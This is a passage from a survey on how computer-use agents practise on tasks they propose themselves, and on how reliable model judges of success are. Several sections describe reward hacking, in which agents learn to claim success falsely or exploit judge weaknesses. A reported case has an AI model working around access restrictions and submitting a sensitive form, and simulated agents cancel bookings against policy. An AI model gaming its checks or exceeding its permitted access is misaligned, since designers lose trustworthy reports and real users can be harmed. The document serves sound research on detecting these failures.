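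Some actions have lasting effects. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on Android phones that run in the cloud. Completely resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system usually just returns to the home screen after an episode, and changes to files or the clipboard can carry over into the next task. Some actions, such as posting on social media, can't be undone even by a complete reset.

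Websites and desktop programs also change. Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They dropped two travel sites because updates had made the tasks there impossible, which left 557 tasks. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that software updates, a move from Linux to Windows, or a different screen resolution could cut an agent's success rate on the same tasks by up to half.

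Grading is harder because the designers can't see the software's internal state. They can look up the position of every object in a simulator, but nobody outside Amazon can read Amazon's database, so a judge has to rely on what appears on the screen. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight to London. The confirmation message does not show whether the agent chose the right date.

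### How PAE practises

Suppose the task is to find the starting price of the newest iMac on Apple's website.

1. **Proposal.** A frozen model, meaning one that training does not change, receives the website's name, an example task and a list of requirements. It writes 25 tasks at a time. For the live websites, the researchers collected 100,000 tasks before practice began.
2. **Attempt.** The agent sees a screenshot of the current page, with a number on each link, button and text box. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of seven actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, go to Google's home page, or give an answer. The attempt ends when the agent answers or after ten steps.
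3. **Verdict.** A frozen judge sees the task, the answer and the last three screenshots, and returns 1 or 0. Its prompt warns that the agent may well make up an answer that the screenshots don't support.
4. **Update.** The agent learns to imitate the reasoning and actions from successful attempts. It learns nothing from failed ones.

In PAE's main experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet was both proposer and judge. The designers ask for tasks with a range of difficulties at the start, and the agent learns from whichever ones it completes. PAE does not make tasks harder as the agent improves.

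An agent that never succeeds would therefore never learn. Zhou and colleagues wanted to train two versions of the open model LLaVa-1.6, which initially completed almost none of the test tasks. So they first trained the models to imitate 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 other websites, although only about a quarter of those attempts had succeeded.

### What the practice added

The table gives success rates on the WebVoyager sites, where the PAE agents had practised, and on 85 sites where they had not.

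| Agent | Practised sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-7B, imitation only | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| LLaVa-7B with PAE | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| LLaVa-34B, imitation only | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| LLaVa-34B with PAE | 33.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.4% | 25.0% |

Practice raised the best PAE agent's score from 22.2% to 33.0%. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model that the researchers tested against, scored 22.6%. The gains on unfamiliar sites suggest that the agents learned some general browsing skills as well as the layout of particular pages.

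Claude 3 Sonnet graded both the practice attempts and the WebVoyager test attempts, so an agent that had only learned to satisfy this judge would also have scored higher. But PAE also raised LLaVa-7B's success rate on an independent test, from 18.0% to 24.6%. This test, WebArena, uses self-hosted copies of websites, where programs can check the outcome. The researchers had rewritten the tasks on two of the three sites to make them easier, because the agent had almost never completed the originals.

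Progress on practice tasks did not always carry over to human-written ones. When Zhou and colleagues removed the reasoning the agent wrote before each action, the agent still improved on the tasks the model proposed, but it did much worse on the human-written WebArena tasks. Both versions used the same practice tasks and judge, so the choice of tasks does not by itself determine how well practice transfers.

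The researchers also gave the proposer ten screenshots from their own use of each WebArena site. Success on OpenStreetMap rose from 19.5% to 21.7%, and the practice tasks became more feasible. The screenshots made little difference on a forum and an online shop, where the tasks involved only basic functions that a model could guess from the site's name.

Practice also helped when a weaker model proposed the tasks and judged the results. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the WebArena tasks itself, but with it in both roles, LLaVa-7B improved from 18.0% to 23.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are better at thinking of web tasks and checking the results than at doing the tasks. Since the experiment replaced the proposer and judge together, it doesn't show the effect of a weak proposer alone.

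### SEAgent's guidebook and harder tasks

PAE's proposer already has information about popular websites from its training data. SEAgent is meant for unfamiliar software, so its proposer has to gather information on what a program can do. It records this in a guidebook, a written summary that it updates as the agent explores.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with LibreOffice Impress, a program for making slides. A judge model describes the opening screen, and the proposer uses this description to write the first guidebook and some basic tasks, such as adding a rectangle. After the agent draws one, the judge reports that a panel has appeared with settings for colour, line width and transparency. The proposer adds these settings to the guidebook and sets the harder task of drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency.

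The proposer's prompt requires at least 30 new, harder tasks per update, with more practice on whatever the agent struggled with. Each task must be specific and possible to start with no file open. The judge also identifies the step at which a failed attempt went wrong. Training reinforces the steps before the mistake and makes the mistake less likely.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each of five programs, including the code editor VS Code and the media player VLC. The average success rate on human-written test tasks rose from 11.3% to 32.2%. They then combined the agents' successful attempts to train one agent for all five programs, which reached 34.5% after more practice. People scored 74.5%. The improvement depended on a specially trained judge. When an ordinary vision-language model replaced it, success on VS Code fell slightly below its starting rate.

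Based on the published counts of successes and failures, SEAgent's own tasks seem to have been much easier than the test tasks. Before any training, the judge passed 70% of attempts at the practice tasks, while the same agent completed 11.3% of the test tasks. The pass rate rose to 76% and then 77% in the next two phases, and fell to 66% in the last. Judge errors may explain part of the gap, but many early tasks were single operations. Prompting for harder tasks does not ensure that they become harder relative to the agent's ability.

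Sun and colleagues also compared the guidebook with NNetNav, a method in which an agent acts first and a model then writes a task description to match what the agent did. With a strong proposer, the two methods did about equally well on VS Code. On Celestia, an astronomy program, the agent completed 12% of the test tasks with the guidebook and 5% with NNetNav. NNetNav tends to produce many similar tasks, so it may miss much of an unfamiliar program. But Celestia has only 33 test tasks, so the guidebook's 12% represents just four completed tasks.

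### Tasks from exploration records and past performance

Xue and colleagues base their tasks more closely on what is on the screen. Their system, ACuRL (Autonomous Curriculum Reinforcement Learning), first lets the agent explore a program freely. The agent also looks through slides, documents or emails that the researchers collected from the web, and is told not to change, send or delete anything. The proposer, GPT-5, receives the actions and screenshots, so it can refer to real content in its tasks, for example by asking the agent to connect the top of a pyramid on slide 5 to a particular label.

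The agent attempts each task eight times, and its success rate determines what the proposer should write next.

| Success rate | Next task |
|---|---|
| Over 70% | A more complex task in a new scenario |
| 30% to 70% | A task of similar difficulty with a different purpose or content |
| Under 30% | A simpler task that practises one skill the agent lacks |

Like the learnability score p(1 − p), these rules favour tasks that the agent sometimes completes, but when the agent always fails a task, ACuRL replaces it with a simpler one.

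People judged 94% of a sample of 144 tasks to be valid. The other eight were ambiguous, lacked information, or required a function the program did not have. After three rounds of practice on Impress, one agent's success rate rose from 31.1% to 40.7%. It reached only 36.4% when the proposer received no feedback on earlier performance, and 32.6% when the agent kept practising the first round's tasks. In a spreadsheet program, the same method raised the success rate only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

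Self-set practice may be most useful when software changes, because designers don't have to write new tasks for every version. The agent's success rate on spreadsheet tasks fell after a move from Linux to Windows, but three rounds of practice more than doubled the lower rate.

The agent in *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explores programs more systematically, working through the buttons and menus one branch at a time. Before trying each branch, it restarts the program and replays the actions that lead there. It records which functions it can use, then proposes longer tasks that combine them. It completed about 30% of long test tasks, compared with about 10% for existing agents. Liu and colleagues want the practice to extend beyond common user requests. This may prepare an agent for unusual requests, but it also deliberately moves the practice tasks, Ĉ, away from the tasks that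 users bring, C.

### The Darwin roadmap

Beechey and colleagues want the agent to make more of these decisions. They propose three stages for the curriculum, the verification of results, and the agent's memory. People do the work in the first stage, an external model does it in the second, and the agent learns to do it in the third.

They base this on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation tend to outperform methods built on human knowledge. They argue that a fixed external model can remove the need for human involvement, but its own abilities will eventually limit the agent. An agent that improved its own curriculum and verification could keep improving.

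PAE's results suggest that this limit is less strict than it sounds. LLaVa-7B, trained with Qwen2-VL-72B proposing tasks and judging attempts, scored 26.0% on WebArena, while Qwen2-VL-72B scored 23.9%. The fixed model's browsing ability therefore did not cap the agent it helped to train, though its ability to recognise success might still do so on harder tasks.

The current Darwin system is far from the final stage. The researchers have not built an agent that sets its own curriculum or verifies its own results. For most of their experiments, they chose eight phone tasks by hand, looking for tasks the agent sometimes completed, and a fixed language model judged the attempts.

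Letting the agent judge its own attempts would also make mistakes harder to find. Designers can check a fixed judge against human verdicts to estimate how far to trust it. If the judge changed with every update, they would have to repeat the check each time. The agent could also come to set tasks that suited its own mistaken idea of success, which would raise its pass rate without benefiting users.

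### What designers can restrict

Designers can limit what an agent affects by choosing the sites it practices on. Practice on a dictionary site is less risky than practice on one that accepts official forms. But PAE's agent can go to Google from any page, and in one test it learned to use Google when it could not find a link on GitHub. The list of practice sites therefore confines the agent only if designers also block other addresses.

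PAE's seven actions do not include running code, but a click can do whatever the page allows, such as submitting a form or deleting a file. Designers would gain more control by blocking particular buttons or requests than by shortening the list of actions.

Designers can steer PAE's proposals by choosing which screenshots to provide, and ACuRL's by choosing which documents the agent reviews. They have less control over SEAgent's guidebook, because it depends on what the agent discovers.

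PAE's prompt tells the task proposer to avoid tasks that require a login, which should exclude most purchases and posts. Withholding passwords and payment details from the agent is safer, because it works even if the proposer ignores the prompt. Neither measure prevents an agent from submitting a form that requires no login.

WebArena lets agents practise on copies of websites, so their forum posts don't reach real users. Xue and colleagues run every attempt on a separate virtual machine, so deleting a file doesn't affect later attempts or anyone's real files. A virtual machine doesn't stop an agent from sending messages over the internet, so designers also have to restrict its network connection.

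Copies can also differ from the sites that users visit. Zhou and colleagues found that agents trained on live websites did poorly on WebArena until they had imitated further examples there. One reason is that WebArena's copy of OpenStreetMap returns nothing for searches such as "pittsburgh to new york", which commercial map sites can handle. Agents that practice on copies could likewise do poorly on live sites.

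When a full reset takes too long, the agent can learn to clean up after itself. Beechey and colleagues divide some tasks into setup, the main task and cleanup, in which the agent restores the phone, for example by deleting a file it created. In a test with eight tasks, the agent learned setup and cleanup without doing worse on the main tasks. Cleanup can't reverse some actions, such as sending a message that someone has already read.

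### Screening tasks for harm

The proposer prompts for SEAgent and ACuRL, and PAE's prompt for live websites, set requirements such as feasibility, clarity and variety, but none includes an instruction to avoid harmful tasks. OMNI-EPIC's prompt does include one, although its robot acts only in a simulator. In the current Darwin experiments, people choose the tasks and can leave out harmful ones.

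A feasible task can still be harmful. Zhou and colleagues mention creating a Reddit post as a task that a website supports, and viewing other users' protected information as one that it may not. A feasibility check would exclude the second task only if the website protected that information. A task to post a false product review could be feasible, specific and easy to verify from a screenshot.

Checking the wording of tasks would not be enough either, because an agent can do harm while carrying out an innocent request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. These cases occurred during evaluations and internal use, not during training on self-proposed tasks. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed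 Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company found minimal real-world impact but suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

Training could repeat such mistakes many times. PAE collects 4,096 attempts on live websites in each round. If the agent submitted a form by mistake in one attempt out of 1,000, that would be about four forms per round. If it then completed the task, it would also learn to repeat the mistake, because PAE trains it to imitate every action in a successful attempt. PAE's judge gets only the last three screenshots, so it could easily miss an earlier mistake.

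ACuRL's judge compares the screen before and after an attempt, and its prompt requires it to fail any attempt that made unrelated changes. This discourages side effects that are visible on the screen. The rule doesn't help when the task itself is harmful, because the harmful change is then what the judge checks for.

Sun and colleagues suggest adding safeguards to SEAgent's judge and filtering the agent's behaviour after release. A filter added at release can't block harmful actions during training, so an agent that trains on live systems would need one from the start. Practice on ordinary tasks might also change how an agent responds to dangerous requests, so *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares SEAgent's safety before and after training.

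## AgentRewardBench: how reliable learned judges of success are

Benchmark designers usually write a checking program for each task. They can't do this for a system that invents its own tasks, because they don't know the tasks beforehand. A language model can write a check along with each task, as in OMNI-EPIC, but many such checks are useless. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 68 to 75 of the 222 model-written checks in one batch rejected every attempt, good or bad, so a learner would get no reward from them.

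The alternative is a single judge for all tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a video clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Earlier learned detectors were often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data, so each new task needed more human labels. Du and colleagues trained a general vision-language model on labelled clips, and it outperformed specialised detectors on unfamiliar instructions and camera views. Many judges of web and desktop agents now work similarly, often using a prompted model without extra training.

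### Precision, recall and two kinds of error

A judge can accept a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one, which is a false negative. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 30 of the successes and 15 of the 60 failures.

- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded: 30/45, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts: 30/40, or 75%. The other 25% is the false negative rate.
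- The false positive rate is the share of failures that the judge accepts: 15/60, or 25%.

Precision matters most when an agent learns by imitating accepted attempts, because every false positive becomes an example to copy, whereas low recall mainly wastes good attempts.

### What the experts' labels showed

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents based on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and office work. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, had side effects or got stuck in a loop. The researchers compared 12 model judges with these labels. The table shows some of the results for the judges and for the benchmarks' own checking rules.

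| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav's judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Checking rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. In one case, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge repeated the description.

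The checking rules were too strict. One rejected a full sentence that gave the correct answer because it required the exact text "Acadia National Park". The rules and the GPT-4o judge could also rank agents wrongly. On the WebArena tasks, both put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead of the GPT-4o agent, but the experts gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 33.3% and the GPT-4o agent 42.3%.

Side effects were harder to detect than success. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

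Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A second expert relabelled part of the data and agreed with the first on 89.3% of attempts. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines.

### Judges in 2026

Newer models have passed 70% precision, but they miss more successes. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested judges including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 292 attempts from AgentRewardBench, 32% of which had succeeded. These general-purpose models reached 77% to 89% precision but only 35% to 65% recall. Kev-4B, a small model that outputs a probability without writing any text, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall.

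Rosset and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they upgraded an existing judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Its false positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria before it sees the attempt, then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On 140 attempts, its false positive rate was 1% and its false negative rate was 32%. On another 106, the rates were 8% and 31%.

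*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts from websites, phones and desktop computers. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. It accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures. Its accuracy was 69.7% on 284 hard cases, many of which the human labellers had disagreed about. A judge that always answered "fail" would have done equally well on these cases, since about 70% of them were failures.

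False positives outnumbered false negatives by three to one across all 27 judges. One reason is that the judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's reasoning and list of actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the three tended to make the same mistakes.

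A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied simulated customer-service agents and found that a judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed an attempt twice. In 11 attempts the agent had changed a customer's records against company policy, for example by cancelling a booking it was not allowed to cancel. The judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had occurred. However, the rule requires information about what the task calls for, and somebody or something has to supply that information when the task is self-proposed.

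Self-proposed tasks may also be impossible, and judges are still poor at recognising this. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits long computer tasks into steps and compares GPT-5.6 with human labellers. The model scored within about three points of the labellers at identifying which steps the agent had completed, but at identifying which steps were feasible it scored 61.9 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for people.

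### What the error rates mean for training

Let s be the true success rate on a task, a the judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The judge rewards s(1 − b) of all attempts correctly and (1 − s)a wrongly, so the share of rewarded attempts that are failures is

(1 − s)a / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a]

On the full OSReward set, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards 11.1% of failures (a) and misses 8.9% of successes (b). At these rates, in 1,000 attempts at an easy task with a true success rate of 80%, the judge would reward 729 of the 800 successes and 22 of the 200 failures, so 3% of its rewards would be wrong. If the task were hard, with a true success rate of 2%, it would reward 18 of the 20 successes and 109 of the 980 failures, so 86% of its rewards would be wrong.

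The next table repeats the calculation for other success rates and for the Universal Verifier, using the better of its two results.

| True success rate | Wrong rewards, Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong rewards, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 52% | 12% |
| 2% | 86% | 42% |

The Universal Verifier's column uses a false positive rate of 1%. With its other result, 8%, the column would nearly match Claude's. Designers therefore need to know a judge's false positive rate very precisely before using it on hard tasks, and about a hundred labelled attempts may not be enough to measure it that precisely.

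The formula also shows which error is more worth reducing. The ratio of wrong rewards to correct ones is

[a/(1 − b)] × [(1 − s)/s]

The first factor depends on the judge and the second on the task. On the 2% task, the second factor is 49. If Claude Opus 4.8 detected every success, the share of wrong rewards would fall only from 86% to 84%. Halving its false positive rate instead would lower the share to 75%.

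For the same reason, a precision figure applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on. Kev-4B's results imply that it accepted about 22% of the failures in Subramanian's sample. If 5% of attempts had succeeded instead of 32%, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 17%.

These calculations assume that the judge errs equally often on every task, which probably overstates its reliability. On OSReward's hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 30% of the failures as successes.

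The judge's errors can also distort the proposer's reward. An impossible task should get zero reward under p(1 − p). But if the judge marks 11.1% of failures as successes, the task's measured solve rate is 11.1% and the proposer's reward is about 0.10. At a false positive rate of 30%, the reward is 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. A gate that keeps tasks with intermediate solve rates could also let this task through.

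### Why training makes the errors worse

A judge's error rates depend on the attempts it sees, and training changes those attempts. Suppose an agent has two ways to approach a hard task. If it makes a real attempt, it succeeds 5% of the time, and a judge with Claude's error rates accepts about 15% of all such attempts, whether or not they succeed. If it skips the work and writes a confident report that the task is done, the judge accepts 60%. Reinforcement learning makes the second approach more common, so the judge's false positive rate on the agent's attempts climbs from 11% towards 60%, although the judge has not changed.

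The 60% is invented, but some judges have larger weaknesses. On reasoning questions, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can be enough to make a judge accept a wrong answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), such tricks raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A learner can exploit a weakness without knowing about it, because it only has to stumble on the behaviour once and get rewarded.

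Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, saw this happen in an assembly task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and put it in place. A vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded, and it often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut. The judge's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five training runs. A designer who looked only at the reward curve would have thought training was going well.

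False negatives seem to do less damage than false positives. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow instructions in three games, with extra rewards based on how well a vision-language model judged their behaviour to match the instruction. These agents often did worse than agents given a bonus just for exploring. With an instruction like "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent may receive the extra reward as soon as it picks up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents kept to easy actions that earned the extra reward, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of harder actions that required good timing.

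Huang and colleagues compared the two errors directly by training agents on artificial rewards that contained one kind or the other. False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. The researchers also give a theoretical reason. A reward for partial progress acts as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. If the estimate is never too high, there is a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. False positives raise this limit, while false negatives don't change it. So false positives can do more harm, but they won't necessarily, since a judge that rejected every success would also stop the agent from learning.

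### Tuning the judge's prompt with demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, improves the judge before training starts. It needs a few demonstrations of the task by a person or a scripted controller, usually between three and ten. Each one is cut off after every step to make many short clips, which count as failures until the point where the demonstration succeeds. A second model looks at the clips that the judge got wrong and rewrites the judge's instructions. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher on

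(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted)

The small weight makes false positives lower the score far more than false negatives do, but it can also favor instructions that make the judge always answer "no". Such instructions score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while instructions that reject 99% of failures and accept 90% of successes score only 0.999. The search rarely recovered once it had reached an always-"no" prompt, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

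Robots trained with the tuned judge did better than robots trained with other vision-language judges on a range of simulated tasks. The method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, but it is harder to apply to self-proposed tasks, because nobody has demonstrated them. The failures used for tuning are all unfinished parts of good attempts, so they don't include the strange failures that a learner may discover later. The prompt also stays fixed during training.

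### Correcting for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, leave the judge as it is and adjust the reward. They first estimate a and b on tasks set aside for this purpose, using attempts with known outcomes. They then replace each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (v − a)/(1 − a − b)

With Claude Opus 4.8's rates, an accepted attempt would get a reward of 1.11 and a rejected one −0.14. The average reward would then be 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures, as with a perfect judge.

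They tested the correction on desktop agents, using a much weaker judge that received only the final screenshot. The table gives success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

| Test | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in every case, but it does not stop an agent from exploiting the judge. It subtracts the same number from every verdict and divides by the same positive number, so the behaviour that earned more before the correction still earns more after it. In the earlier example, the agent that falsely reports success would get an average corrected reward of 0.61, and the agent that really tries would get 0.05. The gains in the table may come from the rewards' new scale, which Sumyk and Kosovan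 say can affect their training algorithm in practice. Algorithms that score each attempt relative to others at the same task would cancel most of the effect.

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the rates may change as the agent improves. Designers could label new attempts during training and update the estimates. That would reveal a rising false positive rate, but it would bring back some of the human work the judge was meant to replace. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes other defences, such as requiring several verdicts to agree or having a model check the result in the software, but it lists keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem.

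### Explorer-Zero: the proposer takes the test first

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, do without a learned judge. Their proposer has to carry out its own task, much as Alice does in asymmetric self-play, but it also describes the task in words. One round goes as follows:

1. The proposer explores the environment and announces a task that seems possible.
2. It carries out the task. When it completes a useful intermediate step, it can name the step, and the system saves the state of the environment.
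3. It writes the final description, and the system saves the final state.
4. The environment returns to its starting state. The learner sees only the description and attempts the task.
5. The system compares the changes the learner made with the changes the proposer made. If the final states match, the learner earns 1. Otherwise it earns the fraction of intermediate states that it reached.

The proposer's reward is highest when the learner succeeds half the time, with bonuses for naming intermediate steps and using varied actions.

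The researchers tested the method in two text-based worlds and in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The trained agent completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.7% for an agent trained on human-written tasks and about 52% for one trained with an earlier method, in which a model writes a checking program for each task.

A learner gains nothing here by confidently claiming a false success, because its words don't affect the comparison of states. But the saved state is only a good test if it matches the description. Suppose the proposer describes its task as "make a playlist of my three most-played songs" but puts the wrong songs in the playlist. A learner that picks the right songs will fail, while one that repeats the mistake will pass. Explorer-Zero's filter would not catch this error, because it checks that the apps and objects in the description appeared during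 the proposer's attempt. A vague description can also cause false negatives, since the learner may follow it and still end in a different state.

The method also needs software whose state designers can save, restore and compare, which is possible in AppWorld but not on someone else's live website. The proposer has to complete each task itself, so it can't set tasks beyond its own ability, whereas PAE's judges could often recognise success at tasks they could not do.

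## Absolute Zero Reasoner: one model that sets and solves coding problems

Designers can check a prediction of what a program returns by running the program, so they don't need a learned judge. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a self-play system on this idea in *Absolute Zero*. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one language model writes short Python programs, Python computes the answers, and the same model then tries to solve problems based on the programs. The "zero" means that people don't supply the practice problems and answers, as they usually do. AZR generates its own, starting from one trivial example.

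### Three kinds of problem

Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input. The system hides one of the three, and the learner has to work it out.

- In deduction, the learner sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output. Any input that works is correct.
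- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a written hint, and writes the program. Its program must also give the right outputs for inputs it hasn't seen.

One of AZR's published programs takes a list of numbers, each from 0 to 4, replaces each number using a fixed table, and adds up the results. In the table, 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same. The list 1, 2, 3 therefore gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In an abduction problem with the output 4, the list 1, 2, 3 is a correct answer, but so is a list containing only 4 or a list of two zeros.

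### One problem through the loop

1. **Seed.** The researchers supply the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With this as its first example, the model writes 256 valid programs with inputs before any training. Zhao and colleagues note that it could have started without the seed.
2. **Proposal.** The model, now as proposer, gets six examples from its collection and instructions to write something different and challenging. Suppose it writes the number-replacing program, with the list 1, 2, 3 as input, for a deduction problem.
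3. **Checks.** Python runs the program. The system rejects a program that crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package, or gives different outputs in two runs. This one passes, and Python's output, 4, becomes the correct answer.
4. **Attempts.** The same model, now as learner, tries the problem eight times. It can't run the program, so it has to trace the steps in writing. Python compares its answers with 4.
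5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles. The learner earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and problem type, so it doesn't penalise induction answers just because induction is harder.
6. **Reuse.** The program joins the collection, where it can serve as an example for new proposals or as the basis of an induction problem.

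For an induction problem, the proposer writes ten inputs and a hint, and Python computes the outputs. The learner sees five of the input-output pairs. In the published example, those five are just enough to work out the whole replacement table, provided the learner infers that the program replaces numbers and adds them up. The hint contains only a description of the type of input and output and an instruction to find the rule.

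### A reward for hard problems

With p as the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and r = 1 − p otherwise

The reward is 0.875 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts, 0.5 for one solved in four, and 0.125 for one solved in seven. It is therefore highest for the hardest problem that the learner still solves once, although Zhao and colleagues describe their aim as moderate difficulty. The learnability score, p(1 − p), would instead be highest for four successes.

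The proposer should not aim for a true solve rate of one in eight, though. The learner would fail all eight attempts at such a problem about 34% of the time, and the proposer would then earn nothing. If attempts are independent and p is the true solve rate, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with problems the learner solves about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the best solve rate would be about 6%. The number of attempts therefore affects the target difficulty, even if designers choose that number only to save computation.

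A problem can have a suitable solve rate and teach nothing, like a level decided by a coin toss. For example, the model might invent a program that performs thousands of arithmetic steps on a number and returns the remainder after dividing by four. The program would pass the determinism check, but the learner could only guess the answer. It would be right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate that earns the highest reward.

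Zhao and colleagues found milder signs of wasted difficulty. The proposer's programs were slightly more complex, on average, than the learner's programs for the same job, which suggests that the proposer made some code needlessly complicated. In another experiment, the proposer had to build new programs out of earlier ones, but the new programs often just returned the earlier program's result, which added no difficulty.

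Some programs, most often in abduction tasks, also contained the answer in a global variable, a value defined outside the main function. Removing these variables lowered performance, so Zhao and colleagues left them in. They suggest that the learner may still benefit from reasoning toward an answer it can already see.

### How the difficulty changes during training

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, took 800 deduction problems from different points in AZR's training and gave them all to a trained AZR model and the model it had started from. Solve rates were lower on the later problems. Since neither model changed during the test, the problems must have become harder. AZR also wrote longer answers to the harder problems.

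Chae and colleagues then tried a lower target difficulty, with a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5| for problems that the learner sometimes solved. Four successes now earned 1, while one or seven earned 0.25. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that the shape of the reward alone does not explain AZR's gains.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They trained a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, which initially averaged 39.8 on coding and maths tests. Full AZR training raised the average to 46.8, and training only the learner raised it to 45.4. In the second case, the proposals still changed because both roles share one network, but the proposer's reward had no effect on them. *CompassPlay* found that the proposer's reward made a similarly small difference for a coding model of the same size. Accuracy on coding tests rose from 46.6% to 55.0% with only the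 learner trained, and to 56.9% with AZR's proposer reward.

Training the proposer may also have a drawback. Chae and colleagues found that the model's outputs became more predictable during training, but this happened more slowly in a 3B model when they left out the proposer's updates.

### What people decided

AZR's designers gave up choosing individual problems, but they still made most of the decisions that shape them.

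- **The starting model.** Zhao and colleagues started from models that other developers had already trained on large amounts of human text and code. The choice mattered. A 7B coding model began with a lower maths score than the general-purpose version, 23.9 compared with 27.5, but finished slightly ahead of it.
- **The three problem types.** When the general-purpose model practised only deduction, its average score reached 43.3 instead of 46.8.
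- **The prompts.** They ask for problems that work like an IQ test and need many steps of reasoning. They also suggest techniques and structures that programmers study, such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming.
- **The banned packages.** The published list has 15 entries, including packages for random numbers, dates and launching other programs. The paper's text also describes shutil, which can delete whole folders, as restricted, but the list omits it. A list of forbidden names is a weak barrier in any case, and Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate code-execution service for safety.
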